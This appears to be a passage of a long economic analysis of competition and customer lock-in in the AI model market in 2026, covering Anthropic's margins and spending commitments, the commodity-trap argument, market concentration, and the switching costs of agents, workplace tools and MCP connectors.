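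Ending a generous flat rate resembles the second-period price rise in the two-period model, but Anthropic was more likely trying to get rid of users who cost more than they paid. A company harvesting locked-in customers should raise prices most for those who find it hardest to leave, and people who use another company's agent can often switch it to another company's model.

Customers who disliked the terms found alternatives. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought mostly from Anthropic in the spring of 2026 and mostly from OpenAI by the autumn. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, one of Anthropic's largest customers, built its Composer 2.5 model on open weights from Moonshot. At a conference in September, business customers said that open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping them control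 costs without getting less from AI, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. CodeRabbit and Cursor's maker are software companies with skilled engineers, so they can leave a supplier more easily than most customers.

### What does Anthropic earn on a token?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, according to Kahn. That is a gross margin of 85%, the figure Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. It is higher than the 75% typical of business software, even though each request to a model costs its seller money.

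Over a year, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its cost of serving tokens rose by 135%. Working backwards puts its revenue in the first half of 2025 at about $1.16 billion and its serving costs at about $1.02 billion, a margin of only 12%. Serving costs per dollar of revenue then fell by more than four-fifths. Customers got some of that saving through cheaper models, but Anthropic kept much of it. Prices that don't fall along with costs are the fourth condition in the lock-in sequence.

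The figures leave out most of the cost of staying in this business. Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, four times what it spent on computing to serve customers. If its prices had been 26% lower and customers had used the same amount, its revenue would have covered both kinds of computing but left nothing for staff, sales or offices. The amount counted as research also depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs. Other published margins are lower. Anthropic told one business partner that its margin on existing models was about 75%, and the Financial Times reported more than 80% before Anthropic shares revenue with partners such as Amazon.

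Whether research should count as a cost depends on how long a model keeps its lead. Business software can earn back its cost over decades, but an AI model usually loses its lead within months, and a seller that stopped training new models would soon struggle to charge a premium. Research is therefore closer to a running cost, which token prices have to cover.

Anthropic is far from earning the lasting profits above the cost of capital that the CMA found at Amazon and Microsoft. It made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Without a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of around 2% of revenue, compared with 37% at AWS in 2024. Anthropic's low profits don't mean that each customer pays a competitive price, since a company can charge locked-in customers high prices and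 spend the proceeds on growth.

Average costs can also mislead when computing power is short. Anthropic arranges its main supply 12 to 18 months ahead and buys more expensive capacity at short notice if demand turns out higher, according to *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year supply. That was about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure in the quarter. The next customer's tokens may therefore have cost Anthropic far more than the average token did in the first half of the year. This is a reason, unrelated to lock-in, to end a discount at the promised amount.

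### Telling the three kinds of premium apart

A customer may pay more than a rival would charge because switching is difficult, because the model is better, or because computing capacity is scarce and the provider has it available. Each of these causes should produce different evidence.

| What happens | If the premium comes from switching costs | If it comes from a better model | If it comes from scarce computing power |
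|---|---|---|---|
| A new and an old customer buy the same thing | The old customer pays more | Both pay the same | Both pay the same |
| A rival releases an equally good model | Old applications stay, new ones go to the rival | The premium shrinks quickly | The premium lasts while the rival is also short of capacity |
| The seller opens new data centres | No change | No change | The premium shrinks |
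| Few new customers arrive | The premium grows | No change | The premium shrinks |

Something close to the second row happened in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Over the same months, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, it gave up the $600 million in lower prices and discounts, and CodeRabbit became mainly an OpenAI customer. A premium that depends on quality would shrink in this way.

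But the slowdown has other possible causes. Mowshowitz mentions Anthropic's terms for keeping data sent to Fable, and claims that use dips in the summer. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be nearing its limit. Price cuts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic, like AWS, publishes one price list for new and existing customers. Discounts in individual contracts would be better evidence. If they went mostly to existing customers, those customers must have had a believable threat to leave, but the $600 million figure combines discounts to new and existing customers.

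The evidence on scarcity is mixed. Prices for rented AI chips rose during 2026, but a general shortage would have pushed up every seller's prices, and OpenAI halved some of its prices while Anthropic was enforcing its caps. A shortage specific to Anthropic is a better explanation, because demand for its models had grown much faster than the capacity it had ordered. Anthropic expects to replace its short-term supply with cheaper long-term capacity. If discounts still end at the cap once it has spare capacity, scarcity will no longer be a good explanation for the caps.

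## Could competition between AI model suppliers thin out?

Even a customer that could change supplier in a few weeks gets a better price only if other suppliers compete for its business. So far, more companies have entered the AI model market than have left it. But only about three companies train the best models, and the cost of keeping up with them is rising. Low prices could also drive companies out, because a seller that earns only enough to cover serving its customers has no money left for training.

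### The commodity trap

Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling access to leading models is a commodity trap, a business that needs huge investment but whose product is too easy to replace to earn a lasting profit. They studied six investment-heavy industries, including railways, airlines and cloud computing, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Airlines, for example, typically keep 2% to 4% of revenue as profit, often less than their investors require.

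Their theoretical argument rests on Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical goods compete only on price. Suppose customers consider two companies' models interchangeable, and serving a million tokens costs either company $1. If one charges $3, the other can take all the customers by charging $2.90. The undercutting stops at $1, because below that every sale loses money. At $1, neither company earns anything towards the cost of training its model.

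This is a prediction about the long run. Narayanan and Kapur think the industry is in a transition, in which computing power is scarce and each expensive training run still produces a better model. Anthropic's 85% gross margin therefore doesn't refute the prediction, but nobody can properly test it until the transition ends.

They illustrate the problem with the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that investors may put into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a net margin of 5%, recovering that investment over five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the higher figure is a quarter of the world economy. This overstates the difficulty, because net margin is calculated after subtracting the wear on a company's data centres. Writing off the investment over five years costs $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year. If that cost were half of revenue, the industry would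 need $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year. That is still 20 to 40 times the $80 billion annual rate that Sacra estimates Anthropic had reached by the end of October 2026.

The historical argument is also open to dispute. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, thinks regulation was the main reason that railway, electricity and telephone companies couldn't keep more of the value they created. If he is right, AI companies might keep a larger share, at least until governments regulate their prices.

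### Do the conditions hold in 2026?

Bertrand's result depends on several conditions, and Narayanan and Kapur think AI models meet them unusually well. One condition is that the products are alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed near the frontier, and customers can use public tests to see how close their models are. But customers don't treat models with similar scores as identical. Demirer and colleagues found that such models were often preferred for different jobs, and that none led in every use. The price gap between open-weight and closed models also suggests that customers don't see them as interchangeable.

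Companies' costs differ more than the argument assumes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at $5.4 million. American and Chinese companies paid about the same for a given amount of computation, but DeepSeek-V3 needed less than a hundredth as much computation. The real gap is probably smaller, because the models differ in ability and such figures usually leave out earlier research. Serving costs differ too. Google runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres, while Anthropic rents most of its computing power. If one seller can serve a million tokens for $1 and its only rival needs $1.50, the price settles just under $1.50, and the seller with lower costs keeps a margin of nearly 50 cents.

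Customers can reach an AI model from almost anywhere, so no AI company has a region to itself, as a railway often did. Small countries may still have less choice. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that some global suppliers may not invest in adapting and distributing their products there.

The condition for price competition that held least well in 2026 was that each seller could serve every customer who came. If a company cuts its price to $2.90 but has room for only 10% more work, its rival can stay at $3 and lose few customers. Anthropic was so short of capacity that it bought expensive computing power at short notice. Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient models to end the shortage.

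Sellers change prices freely. Du dates the start of a price war to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which provided GPT-4's level of ability for $5 per million input tokens instead of $30, and DeepSeek offered a model for 14 cents. The statistical evidence for that exact date is thin, because it comes from 60 prices and Du picked the date that gave the strongest result without adjusting for having tried other dates. But the price cuts themselves aren't in doubt. In early 2025, DeepSeek sold a reasoning model for 55 cents when OpenAI's o1 cost $15.

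The condition that switching costs are minimal holds only partly. Narayanan and Kapur say routing tools remove most of the trouble of changing APIs, which is true of the connection but not the testing. For the support assistant, the whole move cost about $36,000. They acknowledge in a footnote that Bertrand's model covers a single sale, so it leaves out switching costs. Since small switching costs can make sellers compete harder over repeated sales, Narayanan and Kapur's argument may survive this objection better than the others.

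### Who would pay for training?

If prices fell to the cost of serving, companies that couldn't pay for training from other income would have to stop training new models or merge. The survivors would have fewer rivals and could charge more.

A textbook economic model estimates how many companies a market can support. N equal sellers split total sales of S, and each keeps 1/N of its revenue after the cost of serving, which comes to S/N². A company stays only if this covers F, the cost of training a competitive model, so the market has room for about √(S/F) companies.

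| Total sales | Cost of a competitive model | Room for | Each company sells | Each keeps after serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $10 billion | 3 companies | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| $360 billion | $10 billion | 6 companies | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| $360 billion | $40 billion | 3 companies | $120 billion | $40 billion |

Training is a sunk cost, meaning a company can't recover the money if it leaves the market. If the market quadruples and this cost stays the same, there is room for more companies. The economist John Sutton argued that in many markets the cost grows too, because companies choose how much to sink. A better or more heavily advertised product brings in more money in a larger market, so every seller spends more on it. He called this kind of spending endogenous sunk costs. If the cost of a competitive model rises fourfold along with sales, there is still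 room for only three companies. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007; first published in 1991) tested the theory on 20 food and drink markets in six countries, where the main endogenous cost was advertising. The theory predicts only the lowest level of concentration that a market can settle at.

Stronger price competition means the market can support fewer companies. Under Bertrand competition, two equal sellers earn only enough to cover the cost of serving, so only a single seller could pay for training. A newcomer would also hesitate to challenge that seller, since it would expect prices to fall to the cost of serving as soon as it entered.

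How far this applies to AI depends on how many customers want the best model. Sutton's later work measures this effect with "alpha", which the Times Higher Education book review *Technological concentrations* describes as the extent to which a company can benefit from its research spending. Alpha would be high if a slightly better model won most of the market. In Demirer and colleagues' data, about 90% of tokens went to models well below the best available. The market may therefore end up with a few companies selling the best models, mostly to programmers and others who need them, and many selling cheaper ones.

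The cost of a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. At that rate, it would multiply by 80 in five years. The essay argues that AI companies "cannot stop and harvest", because rivals catch up with any company that slows down. It compares them with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI's chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but the company needed rescuing by 1980.

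According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue rose 13-fold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose 4.3-fold. Computing cost $1.72 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and 57 cents in 2026. (By Sacra's figures, this spending was about $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, less than the $9.7 billion that Kahn gives for research computing alone, so Kahn's figure may include other costs.) As long as sales outpace costs like this, the market has room for more companies.

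### Entry and exit

During 2025, the number of companies creating models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of models rose from 253 to 651. The number of companies running those models for customers more than tripled. But Demirer and colleagues found that most of the new model creators published open-weight models, while the number of companies making closed models stayed about the same.

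Du's figures show sales becoming less concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares, is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal companies. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly like going from two equal companies to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the four largest companies' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but 2,086 is above the 1,800 threshold that US merger guidelines set in 2023 for a highly concentrated market. The shares are also uncertain, because the data sources Du describes cover prices and models, not companies' sales.

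Fewer companies may now compete at the very top. In October 2024, at least 14 had models in the leading class, according to an article about Korinek and Vipra's research for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Narayanan and Kapur count at least three at the frontier in 2026. Much of the difference may come from a stricter definition, because many companies could match the leading model of 2024 but not its successors. A real decline would still be consistent with rising training costs. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) described competition among model makers as fierce, but thought that economies of scale and scope could eventually concentrate the market.

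A company can also retreat without closing. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, began renting computing power to Anthropic in May 2026 for $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Grok models were among the most used on OpenRouter in 2025. SpaceX was still training a new one, so it had not left the market, but it now earns money from a rival's success. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose view Narayanan and Kapur report, expects leading companies to let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products. API customers would then have fewer suppliers even if no company closed.

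Open-weight models limit what the remaining sellers can charge, since they were only three to six months behind the leading models in 2025. Companies are still releasing new ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came out in July 2026. But companies that publish their models are even less able than others to recover training costs by selling tokens, because any host can sell the same model. The supply of open-weight models therefore depends on owners or investors who fund them for other reasons, and it could shrink if those reasons weaken.

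### What Anthropic has promised to spend

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about half is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. The company has to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

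About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion relates to agreements that can still end early or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Even if it leaves the capacity idle, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). These payments fall due only as the three companies deliver the capacity.

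Anthropic's customers have promised to spend far less than it has, and many can leave at short notice. Its prospectus states that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. If demand fell short, Anthropic would have paid for capacity it couldn't fill. Serving another customer would then cost it almost nothing extra, so it would gain from accepting nearly any price. Price wars start this way in industries with high fixed costs, and a company with smaller reserves might not survive one.

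Newcomers might also find a crash harder to exploit than earlier ones. When fibre companies failed, their cables stayed in the ground for others to use cheaply. AI chips last one to three years, according to *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025), while companies spread their cost over five or six. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years but $15,000 a year over two. Assuming the shorter lives, the paper estimates that by 2030 the industry's annual revenue will be more than $1.5 trillion below what it needs. However, the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026, which suggests that older chips keep much of their value while capacity is short.

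### The cloud companies' stakes

Some of the money for training comes from the companies that sell the computing power. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025. The investment firm InterCapital reports that in April 2026 Amazon committed up to $25 billion more, $20 billion of it dependent on milestones, and that Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Anthropic says cloud companies supplied $15 billion of its next funding round, including $5 billion from Amazon.

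Google's support for Anthropic has probably helped competition so far, because Anthropic has needed enormous amounts of capital to stay at the frontier, but it could weaken competition later. Google is an investor in Anthropic, one of its largest suppliers, and a direct rival. If Google cut its prices and took customers from Anthropic, Google's stake in Anthropic would lose value. Anthropic would still owe Google its hosting fees, so Google would lose those only if Anthropic became unable to pay. Google therefore has less incentive to compete than a rival with no ties to Anthropic, but it still has some.

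In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, published by Princeton's CITP, Kshirsagar argues that coalitions led by the big cloud companies could capture gains from AI of the kind that went to the public after earlier investment booms. Narayanan and Kapur think lock-in is more likely to come from the AI companies' own products.

### Could one company pull far ahead?

Competition could also thin out if one company's models became much better than the rest. AI already helps to develop AI. For example, Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design, according to a report that Sacra cites. If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, a small lead might grow until no rival could catch up. An earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), examined the related risk of market tipping,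 in which one supplier ends up with most of the market.

Narayanan and Kapur consider this scenario, which they call a "hard takeoff", highly implausible. They note that it would have no historical precedent and that the main advances in training have spread between companies almost simultaneously, but they leave their full argument to a longer paper. They also say that many investors and officials must plan for the case in which a hard takeoff doesn't happen. That is a good reason to prepare for continued competition, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is unlikely.

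Faster research can widen the gap between models even if rivals stay equally close in time. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and both gain 10 points a year on some test, so the gap is 5 points. If AI triples each company's pace of research once it reaches a certain stage, the rival will still be six months behind, but the gap will grow to 15 points. Customers who need the best model would then pay a larger premium, although the rival would still reach any given level six months later. To escape competition altogether, the leader would need an advantage that rivals couldn't copy, such as a secret method or far more computing power.

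### What could a sole supplier charge?

A company without rivals doesn't need switching costs to charge high prices. Athey and Scott Morton model a country whose businesses buy AI from a single foreign supplier. Suppose an insurer spends $100 on labour to handle a claim, or $40 if it also uses AI. If the tokens cost $5 to serve, competing suppliers would charge about $5. A sole supplier could charge almost $60, which would leave the insurer barely better off.

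Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges as much as it can without making businesses give up AI. That limit falls as more businesses adopt AI, because displaced workers' wages fall and working without AI becomes cheaper. If the cost of handling a claim without AI fell to $85, the supplier could charge only $45. The supplier can charge both a fixed fee for access and a price per use, so if a government caps one, the other may rise. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that forecasts of large gains from AI assume an open market in which users can switch at low cost.

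The model describes a worst case, and Athey and Scott Morton say that open models and fast followers could restrain a dominant supplier. Suppose an open-weight model lets the insurer handle a claim with $50 of labour and $1 of tokens. The leading supplier can charge no more than $11 a claim, because at $12 the insurer's total cost would be $52 a claim instead of $51. If switching to the open-weight model cost the insurer another $3 a claim, the limit would rise to $14. So the insurer's switching cost matters much less than whether it has a good alternative.

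### How cloud computing narrowed to three large companies

Narayanan and Kapur found two exceptions to the rule that infrastructure companies earn little. One is cloud computing, and the other is advanced chipmaking, where the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly. Cloud providers became an exception through managed services, egress fees and committed-spend agreements, which made their product more like business software. They also had to spend heavily for years. Google Cloud didn't make a profit until 2023, so only a company with a large income from other businesses could have become the third big provider.

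Smaller cloud companies such as OVHcloud still rent out servers, much as dozens of hosts now sell access to open-weight models. Both markets have many sellers of the basic product and few of the most advanced one, but the basic product has caught up faster in AI. Customers of a leading AI model have been able to expect cheap hosts to offer something close to it a few months later, which customers who depend on DynamoDB can't expect.

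The model companies also depend on the cloud companies in a way that has no close parallel in the early cloud market. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Google also sells its own leading models. Nolan describes Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure, which could reduce this dependence.

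## Do agents and workplace tools lock customers in more than model access does?

Agents and workplace tools probably lock customers in more than model access does, mainly because users have to change how they work when a company replaces one. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and a customer's data. Changing the model behind an application takes a company a few weeks of repairing prompts and running tests. A company that replaces an agent its staff share also has to move the agent's stored notes about the business, set up access to every tool again, and teach staff to use a different product.

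These products are new, however, and there is little evidence yet that customers stay with one despite a better offer elsewhere. Programmers often use agents from two companies on the same work.

### Where AI companies hope to earn lasting profits

Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of model access down towards the cost of serving it. They think AI companies are most likely to escape this pressure by selling products closer to the customer's work, where they can create switching costs. They describe the industry as a stack of layers, with products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code above model access. The next layer is what they call "intelligence as a service", in which AI works inside a company's own records. At the top are "digital workers", agents that a company would treat more like staff than software.

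AI companies also earn money by helping customers reorganise their work, often through consulting firms. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC includes it in projects for clients, according to Sacra. PwC reportedly shortened one insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. An insurer that has reassigned its underwriters can't easily go back to the 10-week process, so it needs a replacement before it can leave its AI vendor.

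Companies in other industries have tried to escape commoditization the same way, with mixed results. IBM turned itself into a services company as computers became a commodity, and eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo. Telephone companies tried to sell more than connections, but the companies that built applications on their networks kept most of the value.

OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT, not from its API. Anthropic's split is less clear. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions. But the 79% includes much more than model access, because large businesses pay for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products partly by use.

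### How the products could hold customers

A moat is anything that protects a company from its rivals. Narayanan and Kapur describe four kinds of moat that AI companies could build in business products, and a way of charging that would let the companies profit from them.

**Embedding moats** consist of what builds up around a model as a company uses it, such as conversation history, uploaded documents, stored instructions and test questions. OpenAI's Company Knowledge, which connects ChatGPT to a company's internal information, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are examples. A company might be able to replace the model, but this material could be hard to move. Businesses already keep much of their valuable data with Salesforce, Workday or SAP, where outsiders can't freely reach it, which makes such moats harder for AI companies to build. AI companies could instead supply the agents that coordinate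 work across those systems, but this would protect them only if customers couldn't easily switch agents.

**Ecosystem moats** arise when a product becomes more useful as more people build on it, as Windows did when developers wrote programs for it. AI companies haven't managed this yet. OpenAI's GPT store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, was unsuccessful, and Claude's plugins are too thin to give customers much reason to stay. A supplier could also improve its models and attract more customers by training on its customers' private data, but businesses have mostly been unwilling to allow this. Narayanan and Kapur point out that a supplier needs only one willing company in each industry to start, although one company's records may not improve a model enough for that company's competitors to notice.

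**Commercial moats** come from contracts and bundles. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that contracts alone will hold customers for long, because experienced buyers ask for exit terms before they sign and competition authorities can easily read the contracts. They think bundling is more powerful. When Microsoft includes Copilot in Microsoft 365, or Google includes Gemini in Workspace, the AI seems to cost nothing extra, while a separate AI company has to persuade the customer to approve a new expense.

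Behavioural moats depend on the people who use the product. Users may lose the skill to do a task without AI while getting better at directing one supplier's agent. They can also become attached to a model's manner. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users campaigned for it under the hashtag #Keep4o, though much of that attachment was personal and may matter less at work. Buyers often can't judge the quality of writing or advice even after receiving it, so they rely on reputation, as they do with lawyers. A rival could then offer equally good work for less and still fail to win them, even if switching took no effort.

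Suppliers can charge for results, such as a fee for each support request resolved. The support assistant in the earlier example answers a million questions a month for $12,000, or 1.2 cents each. If its supplier charged 10 cents an answer, the monthly bill would rise to $100,000. The company could then switch to a rival that charges by the token and recover the $36,000 switching cost in less than two weeks. Charging for results therefore works only if customers are much harder to move than this company, or if the supplier does more of the job than a token seller would.

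Narayanan and Kapur don't expect this kind of pricing soon, because AI companies can't yet measure results well inside their customers' businesses. A fee per resolved request also encourages customers to combine several problems in one request, and suppliers to close requests they haven't resolved.

### What a team would leave behind

Anthropic released Claude Tag in June 2026, and Narayanan and Kapur think it may be the first product from a major AI company designed to act like a digital worker. Staff give it tasks by tagging "@Claude" in a Slack channel, as they would a colleague. Everyone in the channel shares the same Claude and can take over a conversation that someone else began. It stores relevant information from the channel, schedules tasks for itself, and can follow up on discussions that have gone quiet. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), 65% of its product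 team's code comes from an internal version.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that staff would adopt it readily because "It looks like just another teammate". Anthropic also gave eligible organisations a launch credit so that the whole company could try it. The lock-in sequence starts with this kind of early discount, but sellers also give free trials when they have no prospect of lock-in.

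Narayanan and Kapur warn that an agent like this could become "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". How hard it would be to replace depends on what the customer could take with them when switching vendors.

| What the team has built up | What it could take to a rival | What it would have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of its projects and decisions | Notes, if the supplier allows export | Checking that the new agent uses them correctly |
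| Stored instructions | Most of the text and scripts | Wording that suited the old agent, and tests |
| Connectors to other software | Those that follow an open standard | Logins, and any connector built for one supplier |
| Permissions | The rules, if someone wrote them down | The settings for each channel and tool |
| Staff habits | General skill in giving an agent work | Knowledge of what the old agent did well or badly |
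| A supplier-run environment | The definition of the task | The system that runs the agent |

Memory is the item that most resembles a colleague's experience, and it is already valuable for some agents. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese online retailer Rakuten reported 97% fewer errors on the first attempt and 27% lower costs after it gave its agents memory. If those figures are right, a rival whose agents started without that memory would have to be 27% cheaper to match Rakuten's bill, and its agents would still make more mistakes at first. But these results come from a single customer, and Anthropic chose to publicise them.

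Anthropic stores this memory as ordinary files that developers can export, so another company's agent should be able to read them. That agent may not benefit from them as much, because Claude wrote the notes for its own use. Prompts can also be moved as text, but they don't always work as well with another model.

Claude Tag's memories are separate, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a way to export them. But the conversations they are based on remain in Slack, so a new agent with access to the same channels could read those conversations and write its own notes. Salesforce, which owns Slack, has stopped rivals' AI tools from copying messages in bulk. A team's freedom to change agents may therefore depend more on Salesforce's terms than on Anthropic's.

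Instructions and permissions are easier to list than to move. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) explains that Claude Tag also uses "standing instructions" to decide when to join a conversation. Administrators choose which tools and data it can reach in each channel, so that an agent set up for sales can't pass sales data to engineers. These settings resemble the permission rules that Voss considers the most expensive part of leaving AWS. They are probably simpler so far, because companies have had only months to add to them.

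### Running an agent on the supplier's machines

With an ordinary API, the customer writes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The customer's software sends the model a request, runs the tool the model selects, returns the result, and repeats. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the loop, provides an isolated computer for the agent's code, logs every step, and keeps passwords and access keys in a separate store (Anthropic, *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, 2026).

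The service costs $0.08 for each hour that an agent is active, plus tokens. Suppose a company's agents are active for 1,000 hours a month, and in each hour they read a million tokens and generate 50,000 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million generated, the tokens cost $2,500 and the hourly fee adds $80. The fee is too small to cause lock-in or bring in much profit.

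The choice of model is the stronger tie. Managed Agents runs only Claude models, according to TrueFoundry, which sells a competing product. A customer that has written its own agent loop can try a rival's model by changing a few lines of code and running its tests. A customer of Managed Agents must first build or rent a loop, somewhere to run code, a store for passwords and a way to resume interrupted work. If building them takes one engineer 40 working days at $800 a day, leaving costs an extra $32,000.

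In return, customers get an agent loop that the vendor maintains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared the limit of the text it could handle, so Anthropic changed its loop to clear some of that text. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the fix was no longer needed. A customer with its own loop has to find and make such changes itself for each new model. Notion, which makes software for documents and project planning, runs its agents on Anthropic's service and says an early prototype cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes.

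Customers can also reduce their dependence by running the agent's code on their own machines, which keeps its files under their control, although Anthropic still runs the agent's loop. By default, Anthropic's servers hold the agent's history, files and results, which customers can delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Because the service stores this data, it isn't eligible for zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps none of the customer's data. Customers that require zero data retention have to run their agents another way.

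### Replacing a model and replacing a team's agent

Suppose 200 people in one company share an agent across 24 Slack channels. They have written 40 sets of instructions for it and connected it to 10 other programs, and the company pays $20,000 a month for it. The estimates below assume that IT staff cost $800 a day and other staff $400.

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move and correct the memory | Half a day for each channel | $9,600 |
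| Adapt and test instructions | Half a day for each set | $16,000 |
| Reconnect other programs | Half a day for each | $4,000 |
| Set permissions | A quarter of a day for each channel | $4,800 |
| Security approval | 10 days | $8,000 |
| Staff learn the new agent | One working day lost by each person | $80,000 |
| **Total** | | **$122,400** |

Changing the supplier of the model behind the support assistant cost $36,000, so a rival had to be 25% cheaper to make the switch worthwhile over a year. For the shared agent, a rival has to be 51% cheaper, saving the company $10,200 a month.

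Staff time is almost two-thirds of the cost and the least certain estimate. If each person lost only two hours, the total would fall to $62,400, and a rival would have to be 26% cheaper, about the same as for the support assistant. Two hours may be enough for people who only ask an agent questions, but those who have learned which tasks they can hand over without checking would probably need longer, as Lauren Kahn feared when the Pentagon replaced Claude.

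Growth also affects the two customers differently. If the support assistant answered ten times as many questions, moving would cost about the same as before, so a rival would have to be only 2.5% cheaper to justify switching. If ten times as many people used the shared agent, ten times as many would have to learn a new one, so a rival would still have to be 35% cheaper even if no other cost rose.

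Customers of a shared agent also don't get the yearly model withdrawal that makes switching suppliers easier. The supplier of a workplace product changes the model and does most of the repairs and testing itself, which is convenient for customers but removes an occasion to compare rivals.

Switching is easier than the example suggests in one respect, because the company doesn't have to move everyone at once. Two agents can work in different channels of the same Slack workspace, so a single team can try a rival for a month. The online shop couldn't split its order system between two databases nearly as easily.

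### What the Model Context Protocol makes portable

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, for connecting AI systems to tools and data. An MCP server is a program, often run by the tool's maker, that gives the agent a list of actions, such as finding an invoice, with a description of each one and the information it needs. The model chooses an action and supplies that information, and the server carries out the action and returns the result.

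The standard saves work because each agent and each program has to support it only once. Connecting three agents to 10 programs could otherwise take 30 separate connectors, but with MCP it takes 10 servers for the programs and MCP support in the three agents, or 13 pieces of work.

A law firm that switched from Claude to ChatGPT could expect to keep using several of the same programs. When Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May 2026, it included 20 MCP connectors to programs that lawyers already used, such as the document store iManage, the legal database Westlaw and the AI assistant Harvey (Activant Capital, *Legal AI*, 2026). In September OpenAI announced 26 plugins from legal software companies for ChatGPT. The four it named included iManage, Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw (Ambrogi, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*, 2026).

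When a firm switches agents, MCP doesn't transfer the old agent's memory, instructions or task schedule. The firm still has to give the new agent access to each program and decide what it may do there. A different model may also choose the wrong action from the same list, so the firm has to test it. MCP also doesn't require a program's owner to admit every agent, or to let an agent copy everything the customer can see.

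In the shared agent example, suppose that each of the 10 connections would take half a day with MCP and three days without a standard. MCP would then save $20,000, reducing the cost of the move from $142,400 to $122,400. That saving is worthwhile, but MCP would not reduce the largest costs.

### Using rival agents side by side

Coding agents are the most widely used agents in business, and they may be the easiest to replace. A company keeps its code in its own repository, so one agent can continue another's work. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them when a new release changes which is better.

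Spending has moved quickly between suppliers. Cledara (2026), which sells subscription management software, looked at its customers' purchases in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. In April 2025, companies that bought from OpenAI spent an average of $543 a month there, while Anthropic's customers spent $163. By March 2026, Anthropic's average was higher. By June, Claude Code had overtaken the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to Shopifreaks (2026), which summarized reporting by The Information.

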